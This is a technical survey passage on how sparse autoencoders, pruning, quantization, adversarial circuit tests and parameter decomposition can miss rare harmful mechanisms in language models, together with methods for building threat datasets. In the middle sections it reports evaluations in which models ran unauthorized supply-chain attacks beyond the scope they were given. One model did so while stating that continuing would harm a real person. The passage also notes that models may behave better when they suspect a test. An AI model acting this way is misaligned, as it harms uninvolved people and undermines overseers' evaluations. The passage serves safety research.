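Here a is the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies. Earlier work had found that this direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. To see how well each SAE could express it, the researchers took the k features whose average activation differed most between the two sets of requests. They then found the coefficients c that rebuilt r with the least error:

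relative error = ‖r − (c₁d₁ + … + cₖdₖ)‖² ÷ ‖r‖²

where each d is a feature's direction. It took more than 32 features from the web-trained SAE to beat a single feature from the chat-trained one.

The researchers suspect this is because web pages often mention harmful things but rarely contain instructions to do them. A feature for harmful requests then probably doesn't get one of the dictionary's limited places, just as a feature for a one-in-a-million trigger wouldn't, although harmful requests are far more common than that. The data also mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text, even though the base model is the version before chat training. These results come from one small model, with a single SAE for each combination of data and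 model version, so the exact sizes of the gaps may not mean much.

Later work makes the general reconstruction problem look smaller. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the base versions of six larger models, using web text, and then applied them to chats. Unexplained variance rose by about 5 percent when the text changed from web text to chats, and by another 2 to 3 percent when the model changed from the base version to the chat version. Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, probably because their base versions had already learned from a lot of conversation. So an SAE trained on a base model can reconstruct a chat model's activations about as well as the base model's own.

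The refusal direction was still hard to rebuild. Galichin and colleagues picked 64 features by running the chat model on harmful and harmless requests. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, the best combination of these features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction and left 74 percent of its squared length unexplained. When they ran the base model on the same requests, only 5 of its top 64 features were the same, and the similarity fell to 0.34. They conclude that chat training mostly puts existing features to new uses. A relevance criterion that scores features before chat training can therefore drop some that become important after it.

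The model can also write the data itself. In *FaithfulSAE* (2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues gave each model only the marker that begins a document, collected the text it generated, and trained SAEs on that text. They wanted to avoid text the model can't handle well because they suspected it produces unreliable features. On Pythia 2.8B, two training runs on the model's own text shared 29 percent of their features, compared with 13 percent for runs on FLAN, a collection of instructions. But on each of five other models, runs on the Pile shared slightly more features than runs on the model's own text.

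Self-generated text therefore seems usable as ordinary data, with no clear advantage over web text. It also doesn't help much with rare behavior. If a harmful response requires an unusual request, the response will appear in the sample only about as often as the model writes that request unprompted.

### Calibration data and safety behavior

Companies already make choices like these when they compress models. Pruning removes weights or whole layers, and quantization stores the weights at lower precision. Many methods first run the model on a small set of inputs, called calibration data, to decide which weights matter or how best to round them. This data serves as D in the scoring formula. A practical test of the choice of data is whether the compressed model still refuses harmful requests.

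*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed layers from small models in several families and found that refusals of unsafe prompts fell in every family, from 66–97 percent to 29–51 percent. Short retraining could restore these refusals, depending on the data. The original Qwen model refused 97 percent of unsafe prompts but also 51 percent of harmless ones. Retraining on an even mix that included safety examples restored both kinds of refusal. An automatic method for choosing the mix left out the safety examples, and the resulting model refused 50 percent of unsafe prompts and 6 percent of harmless ones. A test using only harmless prompts would have shown this as an improvement.

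The usual check on a compressed model is perplexity, which measures how well it predicts ordinary text. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) found that perplexity can be a poor guide to safety when models are stored at 4 bits. Its method compares the model before and after safety training, and concentrates the calibration loss on the predictions where the two versions differ most. This made the compressed models behave more safely while barely worsening their perplexity. The method is attractive because nobody has to list the threats in advance. However, it gives no extra weight to harmful behavior that safety training didn't change.

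The choice of calibration data matters more for some behaviors than for others. In tests from *Frequency Matters* (2026), pruning a quarter of a model's weights lowered its score on school math problems from 78.1 to between 74.4 and 76.9 across five kinds of calibration text, and math text did not give the best score. Results like this may explain why people treat the calibration set as a minor detail. But they concern general abilities, which many kinds of text probably exercise, while refusal may depend on much rarer examples.

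The threat inputs used for testing can change the verdict too. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies on two sets of threats. In one set, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The other consisted of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, and the model began its own reply. The main 4-bit format simply rounds each weight to the nearest available value, so these differences don't come from calibration data:

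| Model | Harmful replies when Kaya supplied the opening | Compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | up 6.2 points | down 2.3 points (not significant) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no change | down 10.3 points |

Using only the first set, one would conclude that 4-bit rounding makes Qwen less safe and doesn't affect Llama's safety, while the second set alone would suggest that it makes Llama safer and doesn't affect Qwen's safety. Llama's apparent gain was partly indiscriminate refusal, since the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Kaya also halved Llama's rounding error. With this smaller error, the likelihood Llama gave to ordinary replies barely changed, but it already complied with jailbreaks 5.8 percentage points less often.

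### Building a threat distribution

The first step is to define the feared behavior precisely enough that a judge can tell whether it happened. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, AI models took unauthorized actions against real people uninvolved in the test. AISI's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of incident into a set of simulated scenarios. The feared behavior was an attack on outside software that the instructions did not list as a permitted target. The paper divided it into five stages, from looking into an outside party to trying to deliver harmful code. The stages make the test more informative because a model may often begin an attack even if it never completes one.

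The next step is to collect or generate inputs. Souly and colleagues gave a language model guidance on the situations likely to bring out the behavior and had it write 100 scenarios. Each put the tested model partway through a hard security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed. They ran every scenario five times and simulated the responses to everything the model did, so no real system was at risk. For some further analyses they used only the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behavior in early testing. It is sensible to keep such a subset separate because it provides many examples of the behavior to study, but its rates are a poor guide to how common the behavior is across the whole set.

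The scenarios should also have the model perform the task instead of asking what it would do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation with Mythos 5, the Anthropic model responsible for its most serious part. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add increasing evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. A threat set made of direct questions would have missed this behavior.

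The third step is to mix in ordinary data, including harmless inputs that look like threats. Without these, a component that responds to the style of a jailbreak looks just as important as one that responds to the harm in it. Ordinary data also supplies a sensible replacement value. Suppose that a share s of the threat inputs contain the trigger from the three-coordinate example, so that the third coordinate equals 10 on those inputs and zero on the rest. If one ablates the coordinate by setting it to its mean over the threat set, its mean squared output change is

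100 × s × (1 − s)

This score is 9 when a tenth of the inputs contain the trigger, but zero when all of them do, because the mean is then also 10 and the replacement changes nothing. A collection made up entirely of threats would therefore make the harmful coordinate look irrelevant. The mean over ordinary data is almost exactly zero, and using it as the replacement gives the correct score of 100.

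The final step is to test the simplified description on a different kind of threat. If someone chose the components using requests about fraud, the test might use harassment. A random split of the original requests isn't enough, because both halves will contain the same kinds of request in different words. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives some reason to expect success, since its pruning experiments suggest that different types of harm share a mechanism. In Llama-Instruct, pruning still reduced harmful answers after the researchers disabled the model's refusals, but in Mistral-Instruct the reduction didn't persist, so it had probably depended on refusing. A good result on a second kind of threat could therefore mean that the description has kept the shared source of harm, or only that the simplified model refuses more.

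Comparisons on any of these sets should use rates, because answers to individual prompts are unstable. Kaya found that storing the models at 8 bits changed the judged label on 3 to 10 percent of prompts in the first threat set, without significantly changing the overall rate. A list of prompts on which the original and simplified models disagree would include many such accidental changes.

### How much of the data must be threats

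The three-coordinate example shows how large the threat share has to be. Suppose that we keep every component whose removal causes a mean squared output change of at least 0.05. Let w be the share of threat inputs in the mix, and s again the share of those inputs that contain the trigger. With ablation to zero, the harmful third coordinate scores 0.0001 on ordinary inputs and 100 × s on threat inputs, so its score on the mix is

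(1 − w) × 0.0001 + w × 100 × s

If a tenth of the threat inputs contain the trigger, the threat score is 10, and the cutoff requires

w ≥ (0.05 − 0.0001) ÷ (10 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.005

So threat inputs must make up about 0.5 percent of the data. In a mix of one million inputs that is 5,000 threats, of which 500 contain the trigger. The first two coordinates score the same on both sets, 0.01 and 1, so this description keeps the second and third and drops the first. The required share grows quickly as the threat inputs get worse:

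| Threat inputs that contain the trigger | Smallest share of threats in the mix |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | No share is enough |
| None | No share is enough |

The limit is one in 2,000, where the third coordinate scores exactly 0.05 on the threat inputs alone. If no threat input contains the trigger, adding more threat inputs only lowers the coordinate's score, because they dilute the few ordinary inputs that do contain it.

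A description might instead keep a fixed number of coordinates, rather than every coordinate above a cutoff. If a tenth of the threats contain the trigger, the third coordinate then ranks above the first once threats make up about 0.1 percent of the inputs, and above the second at about 10 percent.

There is little need to mix the data for components that already exist, because one can score them separately on ordinary and threat inputs and keep any that reach the cutoff on either set. The third coordinate then reaches the cutoff if the trigger appears in just one in 2,000 threat inputs, however much ordinary data there is. An SAE, however, learns its features from the training data, so a larger share of one kind of text leaves fewer features for the rest. In an extreme case, the chat-trained SAE for Qwen 1.5 raised the model's loss on web text more than twice as much as the web-trained one.

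### Harm that is common in the right setting

Threat distributions make most sense if dangerous behavior is rare only because the situations that produce it are rare. AISI's results suggest that some dangerous behavior is rare for this reason. Nobody had asked the models to attack anything outside the exercise, but GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, carried out a complete attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs across the simulated scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

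On more ordinary work, Astra looks like the safer of the two newer models. OpenAI reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra's rate was therefore about 0.06 percent on the coding tasks, compared with nearly 30 percent on the threat scenarios, where it did worse than Sol. The two tests didn't measure quite the same thing, because OpenAI's flags covered many kinds of misbehavior, while AISI counted one kind and switched off the classifiers that normally block it. Both results could easily be correct, but only the threat scenarios would have warned anyone about this particular behavior.

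Souly and colleagues measured the models' behavior, not which components caused it, so the results bear on relevance criteria only indirectly. But if a component caused such attacks, removing it should change the output in a large share of those runs. In the three-coordinate example, a trigger present in 29.2 percent of threat inputs would need a threat share of only about 0.17 percent to reach the cutoff. At a 29.2 percent attack rate, 500 runs contain about 146 attacks, more than enough to estimate an average. The necessary scenarios existed because an earlier incident had shown what to look for.

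Models from more than one company show this behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues later ran the evaluation on eight models, and six at least sometimes tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of samples and Astra in 32 percent, while the other four ranged from 0.3 to 8 percent.

### Missing triggers and narrow sets

Small changes to a scenario can remove most of the behavior. On the ten most productive scenarios, Astra completed attacks in 26 of 50 runs (52 percent), but in only 4 of 49 (8 percent) after Souly and colleagues added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. This is useful for preventing attacks, but it also means that one sentence can greatly reduce the share of inputs useful for scoring components. If the people assembling the set had included that sentence in every scenario as good practice, they might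 have judged the behavior to be much rarer than it is.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never tried to deliver harmful code in these scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 almost never did. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of alignment (whether they would behave as intended), a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real. If a harmful behavior appears only when a model believes the situation is real, a scenario it recognizes as a test won't trigger that behavior, even if every other detail is right.

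Simulated inputs can also make a model attack more readily than it would in a real setting. This may have happened with Astra, whose reasoning stated in 89 percent of samples that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Components that score highly on such inputs might partly reflect how the model behaves when its reasoning treats the consequences as unreal.

AISI based its scenarios on past incidents. According to Help Net Security, the institute called information from such incidents a valuable tool, but described detecting failures that no earlier model has shown as "an urgent and open technical question". A threat distribution has the same limit, however many variations on known incidents it includes.

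A set of inputs can be too narrow even when it covers the right subject. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. They selected features using questions about short passages, where the best features were right about 80 percent of the time, then tested them on other material. The features did well on equations with missing variables but badly on yes-or-no questions. Across the new sets, performance ranged from almost random to better than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations.

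At one layer, the same SAE did contain good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and a set of questions about celebrities, but the selection missed them because they weren't the ones that mattered for the passages. Selecting on the yes-or-no set instead made the results considerably worse, and Heindrich and colleagues note that this set contained only one type of unanswerable question. Combining more features improved accuracy on the original material, but elsewhere they did no better than the best single feature.

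Adding more calibration examples doesn't reliably fix this kind of problem. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) tested different numbers of calibration examples for pruning a model that handles images and text. Safety was best at around 64 examples and gradually declined as the number rose to 512. The paper recommends a small but diverse set because a larger one may bring in parts of the network that have little to do with safety. The test covered only one model, so it doesn't establish 64 as a general rule.

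Heindrich and colleagues suspect that part of the trouble is feature splitting, as when the feature for scientists became separate features for Einstein and Turing. A narrow training set can encourage this, since an SAE with thousands of features and little variety to cover can give each small variation its own feature. Suppose an SAE has split "harmful request" into twenty features, one for each kind of request, and the threat set covers only five kinds. The other fifteen features are inactive on every threat input, so they score zero and the simplified description may well drop them. Tests would reveal the omission only if they included requests of those other kinds, rather than just new examples of the same five.

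## Searching for the worst case over inputs and over removals

A threat set can only contain situations that somebody thought of. Another approach is to take a finished simplification and search for the case where it fails worst, without specifying that case in advance. People search either over inputs or over ways of removing the parts that the simplification leaves out.

Give each component a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its contribution, so that 1 keeps the component and 0 removes it. With M(x) and d as in the scoring formula, let M(x, m) be the output with the masks in place. A search over inputs fixes the masks and computes

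maximum over inputs x of d( M(x), M(x, m) )

A search over removals fixes the inputs and varies the masks on the components that the description treats as unimportant:

maximum over allowed masks m of [average over inputs x of d( M(x), M(x, m) )]

The second formula averages over inputs, so a removal that is disastrous on one rare input and harmless on the rest still gets a low score.

### A million pairs of inputs

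In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the worst failures of three published circuits in small models. The indirect-object circuit completes the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit, in the same model, completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLP blocks, continues a Python function's documentation with the name of the next parameter.

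For each input, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its value on a second input from the same task, and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. Combining 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs gave a million pairs per circuit. They then repeated the test with pairs matched as in the original studies:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest | Mean, original pairing | Largest, original pairing |
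|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the full model was nearly certain of a name, a divergence of 14.64 means the circuit gave that name a probability of about one in two million.

In the ten worst pairs for the indirect-object circuit, the object given was always a kiss, a necklace or a basketball. The full model predicted the right name every time, while the circuit's top prediction was "them" in eight of the ten. The two researchers suspect that some parts outside the circuit do nothing in most sentences but become active in romantic ones. Grouping all the pairs by object gave this some support, since the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces. But the worst pair involved a basketball, so romance can't be the whole explanation.

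Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared the same replacement input, a function with a parameter named "file". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", which wasn't a parameter of the function it was documenting. The worst greater-than cases have a less worrying cause. After 1694 the only valid answers are 95 to 99, but the replacement year ended in 01, which allows almost any number. Even so, the circuit's first choice matched the full model's in all ten of these cases.

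These numbers depend heavily on how sentences are paired. In the original indirect-object study, the replacement sentence had different names but the same place and object. Here, any sentence could replace any other, so the test also removed information about places and objects. The published explanation of the circuit doesn't use that information, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider the test fair. Going back to the original pairing cut the circuit's mean divergence by almost nine tenths but its largest by only 40 percent, which left the worst case at 15 times the mean instead of about 3 times.

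Despite the paper's title, the method is to draw random samples and look at the worst results. The indirect-object sentences also come from templates with only eight possible objects, so a sample of them can't answer the paper's question of what would happen if Mary had secret plans to give someone an atomic bomb.

One remedy is to enlarge the circuit, though it may have to grow a lot. On the same task, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that faithfulness in a model without adversarial training leveled off at 85 to 90 percent, and that closing the remaining gap took a much larger circuit.

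### What a high percentile leaves out

The 2024 paper also works out how many samples it takes to bound a high percentile. Suppose we want a figure that the divergence stays below on at least 99 percent of inputs. We draw n independent inputs, sort their divergences from low to high, and read off the one at position

(0.99 + 0.005) × n, rounded up

where 0.005 is a safety margin. With n = 1,049, this value is at least as large as the true 99th percentile with 95 percent confidence.

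The value at position 1,044 out of 1,049 is the sixth largest. About ten of the samples should lie above the true 99th percentile, and the sixth largest falls below it only if five or fewer do, which has a probability of about 5 percent. This calculation works for any distribution of divergences, but the samples must be independent. The million pairs in the main experiment are not independent, because they reuse the same thousand inputs. Treating them as only 1,000 independent samples gives a confidence of about 93 percent, which the paper describes as an underestimate.

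A bound on the 99th percentile places no limit on the remaining 1 percent of inputs, so a trigger that appears in one input in a million barely affects it. Bounding the 99.9999th percentile with 95 percent confidence, using the largest observed value as the bound, requires about three million independent inputs. A failure on one input in ten million could still exceed that bound.

The mean of the worst few percent is a compromise between a percentile and the maximum. One picks a share α, such as 1 percent, and averages the change in output over the share α of inputs where the removal changes it most. This measure, known in finance as expected shortfall, increases when the worst failures get worse, whereas a percentile may not, and it depends less on one unlucky sample than the maximum does. For the indirect-object circuit, the percentiles in the 2024 paper imply that the mean of the worst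 1 percent is between 9.4 and 11.0, about twice the overall mean.

This measure helps only up to a point with rare failures. Averaging over the worst 1 percent gives a rare failure at most 100 times its weight in the ordinary mean. In the three-coordinate example, removing the harmful third coordinate changes the output by 10 on one input in a million, so its score is

10 × 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.001

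The first coordinate, which barely affects the output, scores about 0.29 if its values follow a bell curve. A description with room for two coordinates would therefore still drop the harmful one. That coordinate scores higher than the first only when α is below about one in 40,000, and estimating the score then requires a sample that contains the trigger.

### Two parts that cancel

Suppose that one part of a network adds 5 to the score of a harmful answer and another part subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a description that omits both will pass any test that removes all the omitted parts together. Removing only the second part raises the score by 5. With masks m₁ and m₂, the change in the score is

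5 × (m₁ − m₂)

which is zero whenever the masks are equal and 5 when m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0.

This matters outside the test because a different input might activate the first part but not the second. The harmful answer would then become much more likely, and the simplified description would omit the part responsible. A search over removals can reveal the problem on an input where the two parts still cancel, so nobody has to find an input that activates only the first.

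### Learning which parts can be removed

Parameter decomposition builds this stricter test into the way it divides up a network. It splits the weights, whereas an SAE splits the activations. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction, v, in its input and adds to one direction, u, in its output. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which lets the method separate concepts in superposition.

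A small trained network then predicts the causal importance g of each piece on each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. An importance of 0 means that one should be able to remove any amount of the piece without changing the output on that input. An importance of 1 means that the whole piece has to stay. The importance sets the range of the mask:

m = g + (1 − g) × z, where z lies between 0 and 1

If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.8, it can only fall as low as 0.8. The ideal is for the output to stay nearly the same for every possible combination of z values across all the pieces. Nobody can check infinitely many combinations, so the method draws z at random and trains the pieces and the importance predictions together. In simplified form,

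loss = mismatch with the original weights + output change under random masks + penalty on importance

with a coefficient to balance the terms. The first term makes the pieces add up to the original weights. The second is high if a piece with low importance turns out to be necessary. The third adds up a power of every g, because otherwise the easiest solution would be to give everything an importance of 1.

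In the cancellation example, if both parts have an importance of zero, random masks produce a mean squared change in the score of 25 × 1/6, or about 4.2. The largest possible change is 5 × (1 − the smaller importance), so both importances have to be close to 1 to keep the change small. The method therefore keeps both parts, which the simpler test would have let a description drop.

The 2025 paper tested the method on toy networks with known mechanisms. One of these networks represents five features in two dimensions. The method had 20 pieces available but used five, each aligned almost perfectly with one feature, and left the rest close to zero. Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy transformer that continues repeated sequences, and found pieces related to golf and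 basketball in GPT-2 small.

### Choosing the masks to do the most damage

Random masks are a poor way to find the worst combination when there are many pieces. Suppose there are 1,000 supposedly unimportant pieces, and half each add 0.01 to the output while the other half each subtract 0.01, so that together they cancel. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.09, but keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones changes it by 5.

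The successor method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), therefore searches for damaging masks. The search, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), starts from some set of z values and runs the masked network. It computes how the KL divergence at the output changes with each z, moves every z slightly in the direction that increases the divergence, and resets any value outside the range 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. It then repeats this process. In training, the search takes three steps per batch and carries its z values over to the next batch. In the final evaluation, it starts afresh on each batch and takes many more steps.

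The training loss has five terms:

loss = 0.5 × output change under adversarial masks
  + 0.5 × output change under random masks
  + 0.0002 × importance penalty
  + 0.0001 × frequency penalty
  + 10,000,000 × mean squared remainder

The random masks keep training from stalling early on and from worsening average performance to improve the worst case. The frequency penalty discourages pieces that do several unrelated jobs, because it is higher for one piece that is important half the time than the combined penalty for two pieces that are each important a quarter of the time. The remainder, which is the difference between an original weight matrix and the sum of its pieces, has zero importance by definition, so the search can remove it too.

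Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, which they had trained on the Pile. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, and about 10,000 of these ended up in use. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above zero at each token position. The original model's loss was 2.71. With random masks, the loss rose to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27 percent of its training compute. The loss was 2.94 with only the pieces whose importance was above zero.

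The search for damaging masks gave much worse results, which depended heavily on how long it ran:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 320 steps, removing only material with little or no importance makes the model far worse than such guessing, because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

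Someone who stopped at 20 steps might have called this decomposition fairly robust. A search can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what it has found, and a better search may find something worse. Bushnaq and colleagues call their own search relatively primitive. A proof avoids this problem because it covers a whole region of inputs at once. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires this kind of proof for a circuit.

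The adversarial test also changed which circuits looked complete. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model closes an angle bracket after the text "< u , v". When they kept only the important pieces and removed the rest, 14 pieces were enough to predict the closing bracket. The same 14 failed completely when they applied damaging masks to the other pieces instead. Adversarial pruning left a much larger circuit. For the closely related prediction of closing the bracket after "u", that circuit had 162 pieces.

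In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that this experience casts some doubt on the faithfulness of other subnetworks. That doubt seems justified, because most circuit studies test a circuit by removing the rest of the network in one fixed way, and the 14-piece circuit passed a test of that kind.

### How VPD compares with transcoders

The usual alternative to decomposing the weights is a transcoder, a wide layer with few active features that learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks, VPD increased the loss less than ordinary transcoders did at the same level of sparsity. But this comparison favored VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders train on each block's output.

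They therefore trained transcoders end to end as well. This raises the question of what each transcoder should receive as input. It can be the original model's activations, or activations that the replacements in earlier layers have already altered. The table gives the increase in loss for the kind of transcoder that replaces one block at a time:

| Method and training input | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
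|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD when the test matched the training. The transcoders did several times worse when it didn't match, while VPD did about the same on both tests. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, which lowers the loss without describing what the original blocks do. This explanation seems good, although VPD also had the advantage of training on many different partial removals, some of which resemble both tests.

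Robustness to removals doesn't establish which pieces are right. When the researchers repeated VPD with different random seeds and matched each piece's output direction to the most similar one in another run, the average cosine similarity was only 0.48. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81, and end-to-end transcoders 0.44. Parameter decomposition and transcoders may also be more alike than these comparisons suggest, because *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) rewrites a transcoder as a kind of parameter decomposition in which a piece counts as important whenever its feature is active.

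### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues give a good argument for testing combinations of unimportant weights. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for each training example, chosen only to give the original model's output on that example, and mark each set as important only there. Keeping just the important weights would then reproduce every output perfectly, but the result would be a lookup table that explained nothing about the model. Testing any combination of unimportant weights would detect this, because adding the weights for other examples would generally ruin the output.

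The same requirement makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the model's behavior on one input and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should explain it on both. Otherwise, we couldn't build an explanation of the whole model by combining explanations of single inputs.

They nevertheless argue that complete robustness would be too strict. A model that stores many circuits in superposition gets a little interference from the circuits it isn't using. The 1,000 tiny contributions above are like this interference. They normally cancel, and most people would be happy to leave them out of a description, but an unrestricted search can combine them to change the output by 5. The pair with contributions of +5 and −5 gets the same score, although leaving out both of its parts would be a serious mistake.

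To separate the two cases, VPD's evaluation uses the same z values for every passage in a batch. Interference varies from one input to the next, so masks tuned to one input shouldn't do much on others. In the example, a mask that causes a change of 5 on one input by removing 500 tiny contributions would typically cause a change of only about 0.2 on another, if the contributions have random signs there. The same masks should expose a real flaw in the decomposition on many inputs.

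The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which removals someone might actually make, and on which inputs that person would care about the result. For example, if someone wanted to delete a model's knowledge of biology, the edited model should still work on other subjects, but it needn't work under masks tuned to the noise on one passage. If a removal causes trouble on a few inputs, they think the damage may be limited as long as the edited model behaves as expected on nearly all the others.

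Sharing masks across a batch is reasonable for explaining or editing ordinary behavior, but much less so for finding rare and catastrophic behavior. It gives less weight to any effect confined to a few inputs, which stops the search from exploiting noise but could also make it miss a mechanism that works only when a trigger is present.

### What a search over removals doesn't cover

VPD searches over masks but not over inputs, which are ordinary text. In the three-coordinate example, the third coordinate is zero on every input without the trigger, and multiplying zero by any mask still gives zero. No search over removals can therefore find an effect of masking that coordinate on those inputs. The importance penalty then favors assigning it an importance of zero.

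VPD's 400,000 training batches contained about 13 billion tokens, so a trigger that appears on one token in a million would occur around 13,000 times. The importance penalty, like an SAE's sparsity penalty, is small for a rarely used piece, so VPD might learn to keep a piece for such a trigger. It cannot learn to do this for a situation that never appears in the training text.

Selecting pieces afterward can also exclude ones that matter only rarely. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million. They explain that many pieces have tiny, meaningless importances, and that there is usually a sharp divide between used and unused pieces. But a piece that is fully important on one token in two million and unimportant elsewhere averages 0.0000005, which is below the cutoff. A dangerous mechanism could be lost this way, though this is an inference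 from the cutoff that Bushnaq and colleagues don't draw, and they didn't test a model with a known rare mechanism.

The weights of such a mechanism would still be in the model, either in a piece that counts as unused or in the remainder. The danger is that nobody would look there. The researchers automatically labeled only the 10,000 pieces that were active most often, because the others were active too rarely to label reliably.

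Lowering the cutoff would help only if the importance estimates were accurate for rare inputs. The network that predicts them has about eight times as many weights as the model it describes, judging by its published dimensions, and it learned from the same ordinary text. On an unfamiliar input, it could assign zero importance to the piece that causes the harm, and the description would then omit that piece.

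## Proving a limit on what the discarded detail can do

Showing that a simplification is safe requires a bound, which is a proof that the error stays below some value in every case that meets the proof's assumptions. A search for damaging inputs or masks can find failures but cannot rule them out.

The largest output changes in the three-coordinate example, such as 0.4 for the first coordinate and 10 for the third, are simple bounds of this kind. We can calculate them from each coordinate's range and weight without any data, so the harmful coordinate gets a high score even if nobody has seen the trigger. But the bounds depend on the ranges being right and on the network only adding its parts together, and nearly every network in use does more than add.

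### Linear systems

Control engineers have had a good bound for decades, for what they call stable linear systems. At each step t, such a system takes an input u, updates a list of internal numbers called the state x, and produces an output y:

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

A, B and C are fixed matrices, and "stable" means that the state fades to zero once the input stops. A detailed model of an aircraft or a power grid can have thousands of state variables, and engineers want a model with far fewer that gives nearly the same output.

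Balanced truncation, a standard way to do this, computes two matrices:

P = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + (A²B)(A²B)ᵀ + …

Q = CᵀC + (CA)ᵀ(CA) + (CA²)ᵀ(CA²) + …

P measures how far an input of a given size can push the state in each direction. Q measures how much output follows if the system starts out in that direction and receives no more input. A direction can score high on one and low on the other, like the first coordinate in the example, which is large but barely affects the output. Balanced truncation therefore changes coordinates until P and Q become the same diagonal matrix. The numbers on its diagonal are the Hankel singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which equal the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ. The method drops the states with the smallest values, and for a system that starts at rest it comes with a guarantee:

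size of the output error ≤ 2 × (sum of the dropped σ) × size of the input

where "size" means the square root of the sum of squares over all time steps.

Suppose a system has four states with Hankel singular values of 4, 1, 0.05 and 0.01. Dropping the last two by balanced truncation gives an error of at most 2 × (0.05 + 0.01) = 0.12 times the size of the input. This bound holds for every input, so there is no need to find the worst one. Another standard result is that any two-state replacement has a worst-case error of at least the third value, 0.05, so the worst-case error of balanced truncation is at most 2.4 times the smallest possible.

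P is also the covariance matrix of the states when the input is white noise, meaning independent random values of equal variance at every step. Balanced truncation therefore multiplies a variance by a sensitivity, much as the Fisher approximation did, but it takes the variance over white noise instead of ordinary data. White noise pushes the system in every direction that any input can, including directions that real inputs almost never use.

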